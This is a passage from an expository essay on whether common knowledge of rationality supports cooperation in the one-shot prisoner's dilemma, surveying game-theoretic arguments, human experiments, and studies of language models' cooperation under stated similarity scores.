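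Lederman solves this by dropping the assumption that the generals commonly believe each other to be rational. Perhaps they have never met, and each thinks the other might be a fanatic who would attack regardless, or might suspect *him* of being one. Lederman proves that they can then rationally attack without common belief that they will, even if they believe in each other's rationality up to any finite number of levels.

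In a second example, each player can choose a safe action worth 0 or a risky one. The risky action pays 1 each if both choose it and conditions are good. Otherwise, anyone who chooses it loses 2. Only Row learns whether conditions are good. If they are, the players' computers automatically send messages back and forth until one gets lost. In Lederman's calculation, each message has a 1/10 chance of being lost. If the players are commonly certain that both are rational, they always play safe, however many messages arrive.

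Lederman adds a type of Row who irrationally takes the risky action after sending only one message, at an expected loss of 11/19. A Column who has sent one message and is 60 per cent confident of facing this type can expect to gain 7/19 from the risky action, and so can rationally choose it. Other rational players can then choose it too, once they have sent at least two messages.

Lederman compares common knowledge of rationality to the assumption in physics that objects are points, which is useful in many calculations but gives wrong answers in some. Nobody can deduce from logic alone that another person is rational, so a theory of rational choice shouldn't require players to be certain of it. He allows that some other common-knowledge assumption might produce the paradoxes, but he thinks at least one of these assumptions must be false.

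If Lederman is right, even highly rational people may not satisfy the assumptions from which both camps usually start. This is a bigger problem for the symmetry argument, which relies on common knowledge, than for the dominance argument, which doesn't. The generals don't need common knowledge because each wants to attack if the other does, so a confident belief that the other will attack is enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, a confident belief that Column will cooperate gives Row no reason to cooperate.

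### Uncertainty about the other player's altruism

The remaining assumption is complete information. If Row doesn't know Column's payoffs, the dominance argument still holds. But the symmetry argument requires Row to be sure that Column faces the same problem, which Row no longer can be.

Uncertainty can have more effect when the players care about each other. In Hashidate (2026), *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, the payoffs are amounts of money, and each player values their own money plus a fraction *a* of the other's, where *a* measures altruism. Each player knows their own *a* but has only a belief about the other's, and these beliefs may differ and may be wrong.

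In the 3, 2, 1, 0 game, these beliefs turn out not to matter. Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other 2, whatever the other does. An altruist values that benefit at 2a, and so should cooperate if a is above 1/2 and defect if it is below. A player with a = 0.6, for example, values the outcomes as follows:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3.2 | 1.8 |
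| **Defect** | 3 | 1.6 |

Cooperating is now the dominant action, so this player isn't in a prisoner's dilemma. Only the amounts of money have the dilemma's structure.

Beliefs matter in Hashidate's model when the gain from defecting against a cooperator, T − R, differs from the gain from defecting against a defector, P − S. In one example, the money payoffs are T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −2, so these gains are 1 and 2. A player needs an a of at least 1 to cooperate if certain that the other will defect, but only 1/3 if certain that the other will cooperate. If each player's a is equally likely to be anywhere between 1/3 and 1, there are two symmetric equilibria. In one, everyone expects cooperation and cooperates. In the other, everyone expects defection and practically everyone defects.

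Here too, altruism has changed the game. With a = 0.6, a player values mutual cooperation at 1.6 and defecting against a cooperator at 0.8, so they prefer to cooperate with a cooperator, but they still prefer to defect against a defector. This makes the game a stag hunt, in which each player wants to do whatever the other does.

Hashidate also finds that this cooperation is fragile. Players who distrust their own estimate of other people's altruism give more weight to the possibility that the other player is selfish, and may defect even when the estimate is correct and would support cooperating. A player who puts no value on the other's money defects in all of these games, whatever they believe about other people.

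## Experiments with people and with language models

People often cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, even with anonymous strangers. This supports the symmetry argument only if they cooperate because they expect the other player to make the same choice. Some cooperate out of kindness and others because they misunderstand the game, so an experiment has to separate these reasons to show that its cooperators are following the argument.

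### Hofstadter's twenty friends

To try to rule out kindness as a reason to cooperate, Hofstadter told the twenty friends in his letter to get as much money for themselves as they could, without trying to beat the others or counting on sharing the winnings later. He also told them that they were all about equally bright. Most of them defected, including five of the first seven whose replies he describes.

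Most of the defectors gave the dominance argument. David Policansky compared the choice to pressing one of two buttons while knowing only that button D pays more. Sidney Nagel wanted to cooperate and lost sleep over it, but he "couldn't find any way of justifying it", because his choice wouldn't affect anyone else's. One of the two cooperators, Chris Morgan, decided by tossing a coin. Hofstadter gives no reason for the choice of the other, Peter Denning, whose wife Dorothy defected.

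Some defectors expected the other players to choose as they did, but did not see this as a reason to cooperate. Policansky began his call by asking for his $19, the amount each player gets if all twenty defect. Martin Gardner said that if he wanted to maximise his money, he would choose D and expect the others to do so too.

Hofstadter thought that the crucial step, seeing that reasoning must lead everyone to the same answer, had "eluded nearly everyone". He wished the letter had included another paragraph saying that all the players were very rational, that they should ignore morality and guilt, and that everyone was being told this. Without that paragraph, the friends never had common knowledge of rationality. But it wouldn't have told them which answer was rational, and Policansky could have accepted all of it and still defected.

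After seven replies, five defecting and two cooperating, Hofstadter asked whether he could forecast that about 14 of the twenty friends would defect and 6 would cooperate. He compared this to television networks predicting an election from a few towns. The towns don't influence the rest of the country, but similar pressures act on voters everywhere. Each friend could likewise have asked how well they could predict the others' choices from a sample of one, their own.

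### One's own choice as evidence

Psychologists use the term *social projection* for the habit of expecting others to act as one does. According to Krueger (2008), most people strongly expect members of their own groups to act as they do, but have little idea what outsiders will do. Acevedo and Krueger connect this habit with evidential decision theory in *Evidential Reasoning in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2005) and several other articles. A player who projects expects the partner to match whichever choice they make, and so may find cooperating more attractive.

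*Perceptions of Self and Other* reports three experiments that help separate two motives for cooperating: expecting the other player to make the same choice, and wanting to seem moral to others or oneself. Observers saw cooperators as more moral than defectors, and cooperators saw themselves that way too, so people have a reason to cooperate even if they don't expect a match. But players who projected their own attitudes onto others were also more likely to cooperate, independently of concern for reputation or self-image.

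This fits the evidential explanation, but a link between projection and cooperation could also arise in other ways. A player who expects the other to cooperate may dislike exploiting a cooperator. Another may decide to cooperate and only then assume that most people are equally decent. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter could ask each player, before the choice, to forecast what the other will do if the player cooperates and what the other will do if the player defects. Only someone whose two forecasts differ enough is following the evidential argument.

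Suppose Row thinks that every share of cooperators in the population, from 0 to 100 per cent, is equally likely, and treats their own choice as a sample of one from that population. Row should then forecast that Column cooperates with probability 2/3 given that Row cooperates, and 1/3 given that Row defects. This gap of 1/3 is too small to justify cooperation for an evidential reasoner in the 3, 2, 1, 0 game, who needs a gap of more than 1/2.

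The gap shrinks as Row learns more about other people. If Row starts from the same ignorance and then hears that two of seven players cooperated, the two probabilities become 40 and 30 per cent, because Row's own choice is now one of eight observations. So ordinary projection onto strangers, done correctly, doesn't support cooperation with these payoffs, though it could with payoffs like those in Lewis's version, where a tiny gap is enough.

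Pairing strangers at random also removes any tendency for cooperators to meet each other. If a share q of the players cooperate, a cooperator gets 2q on average and a defector gets 1 + 2q. The "Why ain'cha rich?" argument therefore supports defection when pairing is random.

### Opponents who seem similar

The psychologist Ilan Fischer proposed that people play according to how similar they think their opponent is to them. In his theory, a player estimates the probability that the other will make the same choice, and cooperates if it is above the match-rate threshold for the game's payoffs. The estimate is subjective, so two opponents may disagree about how similar they are.

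In one experiment, 215 undergraduates played a game with a threshold of either 63 or 80 per cent, against an opponent whom Fischer had led them to see as more or less similar. The percentages who cooperated were:

| Game's threshold | Opponent seems less similar | Opponent seems more similar |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | 33% | 59% |
| 80% | 25% | 34% |

As the theory predicts, players cooperated more often against a similar opponent and in the game with the lower threshold. They cooperated most often when both conditions held. This is better evidence than a correlation between projection and cooperation, because Fischer changed the players' sense of similarity instead of just measuring it.

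But people also tend to like those who resemble them, and someone who likes an opponent may put some value on that opponent's payoff. Capraro and Halpern report that in earlier experiments people cooperated more when mutual cooperation brought a larger benefit and less when cooperating cost more. This too has more than one explanation, since an altruist would do the same, and so would a player who fears that the opponent will detect a plan to defect. Fischer's results are what one would expect if people reasoned that their opponent would probably make the same choice as they do, but they are not strong evidence that people reason this way.

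Philosophers often use twins as an example, but a high rate of cooperation between real twins wouldn't show whether common knowledge of rationality leads to cooperation. Twins usually care about each other, so two twins who cooperate for money may not be in a prisoner's dilemma at all. They also know far more about each other than that both are rational. If they play many rounds, each can respond to what the other has done.

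### Cooperating until the other's choice is known

A cleverer design changes what the player knows about the opponent's move. Shafir and Tversky (1992) reported in *Thinking through uncertainty* that many subjects defected when they knew that the other player had defected, and also when they knew that the other had cooperated, but cooperated when they didn't know. The different motives for cooperating lead to different patterns in the 3, 2, 1, 0 game:

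| Player | Knows the other defected | Knows the other cooperated | Doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the dominance argument | D | D | D |
| Values the other's payoff at more than half their own | C | C | C |
| Wants to return whatever the other did | D | C | Depends on the forecast |
| Cooperates only because of an expected match | D | D | C |

The last row of the table is the pattern that Shafir and Tversky found. Kindness doesn't explain it, because a kind player has no reason to defect against someone who has just cooperated. A player who expects the other to make the same choice does have a reason. While Column's choice is unknown, Row can treat cooperating as evidence that Column cooperates too. Once Row knows Column's choice, cooperating provides no further evidence and lowers Row's payoff by 1.

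Shafir and Tversky interpret the result differently, as a failure to think through the possibilities. They point out that these subjects violate the statistician Leonard Savage's *sure-thing principle*. If someone would choose D on learning that an event had happened, and also on learning that it hadn't, they should choose D without knowing. On this interpretation, the subjects would have defected if they had considered each case in turn, but the uncertainty kept them from doing so. Shafir and Tversky explain people's choices in Newcomb's problem in the same way.

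An evidential reasoner can reply that the principle holds only if the choice isn't evidence about the event. The pattern of choices alone doesn't show which interpretation is right, because a confused subject and a consistent evidential reasoner would both choose this way. Here too, asking subjects for a separate forecast for each choice would help, since a subject who gives the same forecast for both can't be relying on a match.

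The result also conflicts with a simple account of uncertainty. If people who didn't know the other player's choice just picked between the responses they would give to each known choice, their rate of cooperation would fall between the rates for the two known cases. Some psychologists model such behaviour with quantum probability, which doesn't require the rate to fall in that range. Busemeyer and Pothos discuss this approach alongside social projection in *Social projection and a quantum approach for behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma*. The quantum approach describes people's judgments and doesn't imply that the players' choices are physically linked.

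Confusion is too common to dismiss. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a computer using the "grim" strategy, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for good. The subjects knew this, so they didn't have to guess the computer's strategy, and they had no human opponent to be kind to. Only 1 to 3 per cent of them behaved exactly as rational choice theory predicts across all the games, and only 3 to 8 per cent did so at least 95 per cent of the time. Cooperating can be the best reply in a repeated game, so this isn't a test of the symmetry argument. But if so few people follow the theory when they know the opponent's rule, those who depart from it in a single round may not be following any argument.

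### Language models without information about similarity

Two copies of a language model are more alike than any two people, and so closer to the replicas that philosophers imagine playing the prisoner's dilemma. The copies can still answer the same question differently, because language models usually choose words partly at random. Researchers can also repeat a single round many times without showing the model the earlier ones, and can read the reasoning it writes before answering.

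*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o cooperated 95 per cent of the time in a prisoner's dilemma, while o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, cooperated significantly less. *CoopEval*, a 2026 comparison of ways to make models cooperate, found that more recent models consistently defected in single-round dilemmas, whether or not the experimenters let them reason first. This doesn't show what a model would do against a copy of itself, because it may have no reason to think that an unspecified opponent's choice is connected to its own.

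Repeated games make the reasons for cooperating harder to identify. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), 25 models played ten rounds. Rates of cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, which cooperated even after the other player had defected. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated up to the ninth round and defected in the tenth, as one would expect from a player who cooperates only to influence later rounds. A player who accepted the symmetry argument would be expected to cooperate in the tenth round too, since the argument applies equally to every round.

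### Telling the models how similar they are

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, directly tested the effect of an expected match. They had nine models play a single round with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and told each model how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own, as a percentage from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. They collected ten answers from each model at each percentage. A model could answer with a probability of cooperating instead of a definite choice.

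The wording took several attempts. An early version said only that the model was a certain percentage similar to its opponent. This was interpreted in some answers as similar values or style, in others as a correlation between the two players' answers, and in others as both players drawing their answers from the same distribution. The final version defined the score as a measure of how similarly the two agents reason and reach conclusions when they face the same strategic problem. It added that each agent was independently trying to maximise its own points and that the other agent saw the same information.

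When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. The scores had very different effects:

| Model | Choices as the similarity score rises from 0 to 100% |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Switch sharply from defecting to cooperating |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Move from defecting to cooperating over several scores |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Moves from defecting to cooperating |
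| GPT 5.4 mini | Defects at every score |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates 70% of the time at a score of 80%, then falls back to 0% |
| GPT-4o | Randomises at every score, cooperating slightly more as the score rises |

The six models in the first three rows all defected at a score of 0 per cent and reached full cooperation at a score between 60 and 80 per cent. Each rate is based on only ten answers, so small differences between models mean little, but the difference between these six and GPT 5.4 mini is too large to be due to chance.

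GPT-4o also behaved differently here than in the earlier study, where it cooperated 95 per cent of the time. Kundu and colleagues told the models to maximise their own points, and such an instruction can greatly change how a model behaves if it would otherwise tend to be agreeable.

### The reasons in the models' reasoning

Another language model searched the written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Maximising one's own payoff was important for every model and at every score, while maximising the players' total payoff was mostly absent. Superrational reasoning became more common as the score rose and appeared in up to 96 per cent of the answers. Kindness therefore doesn't seem to explain the cooperation.

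A model's written reasoning may leave out some of what produced its answer. The models' training text probably also included parts of this debate, so when several of them give Hofstadter's argument, they haven't discovered it independently. Still, changing the scores changed the models' choices in the way their written calculations imply, which is some reason to take the calculations seriously.

Those calculations differ in what they assume about an opponent who doesn't match. The model usually treats a score of 60 per cent as a 60 per cent chance that the other agent makes the same choice and a 40 per cent chance that it reasons independently and defects. Cooperating is then worth 0.6 × 2, or 1.2, and defecting is worth 1, so the model cooperates. In a few answers, the model instead assumes that an opponent who doesn't match does the opposite. Cooperating is still worth 1.2, but defecting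 is now worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3, or 1.8, so the model should defect.

Cooperating is better at scores above 50 per cent under the first assumption, but only above 75 per cent under the second. In one answer at 80 per cent, Claude Haiku 4.5 uses the second assumption and gets 1.6 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting. So two models could accept the same evidential argument and the same score but choose differently, because "60 per cent similar" doesn't specify what happens the rest of the time.

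GPT 5.4 mini defected at a score of 100 per cent. It worked out that defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, and concluded that both players, reasoning the same way, would defect. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same argument when it defected at that score. Both models used the similarity between the players to predict that the other player would follow the dominance argument too, as some of Hofstadter's friends had done forty years earlier.

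### Similarity equilibrium

Kundu and colleagues based an equilibrium concept on the more common of the two calculations. In a symmetric game, each player believes that if they switch to another strategy, the other player will make the same switch with probability b and keep the original strategy with probability 1 − b. A strategy that both players use is a *similarity equilibrium* if, given these beliefs, neither expects to gain by switching.

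Take (C,C) in the 3, 2, 1, 0 game. If Row switches to D, Column also switches with probability b, which gives Row 1, and otherwise keeps cooperating, which gives Row 3. Row doesn't gain if

b + 3(1 − b) ≤ 2, which means that b ≥ 1/2.

Now take (D,D). If Row switches to C, Row gets 2 if Column switches too and 0 otherwise. Row doesn't gain if

2b ≤ 1, which means that b ≤ 1/2.

So (C,C) is the only similarity equilibrium when b is above one half, and (D,D) is the only one when b is below one half. When b is exactly one half, any probability of cooperating is an equilibrium if both players use it. Allowing randomised switches doesn't change these results, because with these payoffs the gain from switching is proportional to the change in the player's probability of cooperating.

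When b is 0, only one player switches, so the test is the one for a Nash equilibrium. When b is 1, the players always switch together, so the equilibrium is whichever common strategy is best for both, as in Hofstadter's superrationality. An evidential reasoner compares the same number with one half. It is the difference between the probability that the other player cooperates if the reasoner cooperates and the probability that the other player cooperates if the reasoner defects. At (C,C), for example, Column is certain to cooperate if Row does and cooperates with probability 1 − b if Row switches, so the difference is b.

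The threshold depends on the payoffs, so changing them is a further test of the theory. If both players get 3 more whenever the other cooperates, the payoffs become 6, 5, 1 and 0, and (C,C) is an equilibrium when b is at least 20 per cent. With payoffs of 11, 10, 1 and 0, the threshold is 10 per cent. When Kundu and colleagues raised the benefits of cooperation like this, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost all the time once the score reached somewhere between 10 and 30 per cent. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 leaves the threshold at 50 per cent, and made no important difference to the models' choices. With more reasoning, Gemini also followed the theory more closely, switching sharply to cooperation at about 50 per cent.

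The theory's predictions were less accurate with three players. In a public goods game, each player can contribute one unit to a pool, which the experimenters multiply by 1.5 and share equally. The threshold for contributing is again one half, but DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42 per cent of the time, and Claude and GPT 5.4 mini didn't contribute at all. Only Gemini contributed at high rates at scores of 60 per cent and above. The theory also has gaps, since some games with three or more actions have no similarity equilibrium for certain values of b.

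As an account of rational choice, similarity equilibrium assumes what Dekel and Gul question, because b is the probability that the players' choices would still match if one of them deviated. Kundu and colleagues use the concept to describe how language models behave, and don't claim to settle whether ideally rational players should reason this way.

### Cooperating because of random numbers

Even for an evidential reasoner, a similarity score justifies cooperation only if it is evidence about what the other player will do. To test whether models take this into account, Kundu and colleagues told five models where the score came from, using ten different sources. Seven were published tests, on subjects such as moral dilemmas, personality and expert knowledge. One was the similarity experiment itself. In the other two, an outside process had assigned each agent a series of die rolls or coin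 tosses, and the score supposedly measured how often the two agents' results matched.

The source of the scores made little difference, even though the prompt encouraged the models to consider how relevant it was. Gemini and Claude responded even to scores based on die rolls and coin tosses, which contain no information about how the other agent decides. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated these scores as noise, though they still cooperated about 25 and 67 per cent of the time, respectively, when the random sequences agreed completely.

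Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when told that a similarity score existed but was currently unavailable. When Kundu and colleagues presented the same information as a percentage difference instead, Gemma cooperated only when the difference was zero, and Claude never did. An 80 per cent similarity and a 20 per cent difference are the same evidence, so a good reasoner should respond to both in the same way.

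These results change how one should interpret the main experiment. A model that cooperates at 80 per cent similarity may write out a sound calculation, but if it would behave much the same after a run of coin tosses, the word "similar" accounts for some of its cooperation. People may make this mistake too. Kundu and colleagues mention a 2004 study in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday, which is another reason to be cautious about Fischer's results.

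The mistake can lower a model's payoff. Kundu and colleagues measured how similar the five models actually were by comparing their answers on four of the tests. The models often differed on one very hard exam, but their similarity scores on the other tests were all between 62 and 99 per cent. Any model that cooperates on the basis of such a score gets nothing against GPT 5.4 mini, which defects at every score, so agreement about morality or personality is poor evidence of agreement about the prisoner's dilemma.

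When the five models played each other with scores from the exam, their average payoff was 1.02, barely above the 1 they would get from mutual defection. With scores from the moral questions, it was 1.73. Kundu and colleagues also had the models judge the similarity themselves from each other's answers and explanations. The models overlooked real differences and rated each other as highly similar even on the exam, so they cooperated more and their average payoff for the exam rose to 1.62.

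### Copies, strangers and shared histories

Models might cooperate with copies out of something like loyalty, not because they expect the copy to choose as they do. To separate these motives, Za, Panos and Čuhel varied whether the other player was the same model and whether it would reach the same conclusion. Their study covered seven models and more than 200,000 decisions (*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*). Models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choice was correlated with their own as with a copy whose choice was also correlated. Cooperation depended on the expected correlation, as the evidential argument requires, and the other player's identity had no further effect.

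Knowing that they are identical doesn't always help players. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that models benefited from knowing they faced a copy only in games that reward making the same choice, such as the stag hunt. In games where the players need to choose differently, the knowledge could make results worse, because both copies settled on the same action and had no way to break the tie. Hofstadter's twenty telegram senders have the same problem, and their solution is to randomise.

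In all the experiments above, the researchers told the models that they were similar. Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, instead had models infer their similarity. According to Kundu and colleagues, each agent saw either a full record of its earlier play with the other, or records of both agents playing against the same third parties. The second arrangement is more informative because the agents have never met, so they can't be rewarding each other for past cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues report that in simple social dilemmas, models that planned optimally consistently settled on stable cooperation.

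Meulemans and colleagues explain this with a theoretical *embedded* agent, which is uncertain about its own future actions and predicts them along with everything else. If the agent has evidence that another behaves as it does, deciding to cooperate leads it to predict that the other will cooperate too. They call the stable outcomes of such reasoning *embedded equilibria*, and say that the cooperation contradicts the classical prediction of mutual defection. It doesn't contradict the theorems, which assume that a player's beliefs about the other stay fixed while the player compares actions. These agents break that assumption because they have a record of behaviour. Two prisoners who know only that both are rational don't have one.

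Models' stated views on decision theory are also changing. Oesterheld and others asked models a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems in 2025 and found that more capable models viewed evidential decision theory more favourably, according to Kundu and colleagues. Anthropic found the same trend when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026. This trend is compatible with recent models defecting when nothing links the two choices, because evidential decision theory also recommends defecting in that case.

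### What behaviour can tell us about ideal reasoners

The symmetry argument is about what perfectly rational players should do, so the number of players who cooperate or defect in an experiment can't prove or refute it. Similarly, most people get some logic puzzles wrong, but that doesn't change the correct answers.

Behaviour is more relevant to the assumption that one problem has one rational answer. GPT 5.4 mini and Gemini 3 Flash faced the same game, with the same prompt and a score of 100 per cent, and one always defected while the other always cooperated. Neither choice depends on an arithmetic mistake. Defecting follows from the causal comparison and cooperating from the evidential one, so a defender of the argument who says that one model reasoned badly has to show independently which comparison a rational player should make.

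Experiments can also measure how strongly real players' choices are correlated, which an evidential reasoner needs to know. A high match rate isn't enough, since two copies of GPT 5.4 mini would match in every round just by always defecting. Researchers have to change something that affects the choice, as Kundu and colleagues did with the scores, and see whether both players respond the same way.

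In the experiments that produced the most cooperation, players received information about similarity or correlation. The symmetry argument is supposed to show from common knowledge of rationality alone that the players' choices will match, so a closer test would tell the players only that both are perfectly rational and that this is common knowledge. Za and colleagues did something a little like this when they gave different families of models identical instructions about being rational, and some families responded in opposite ways.
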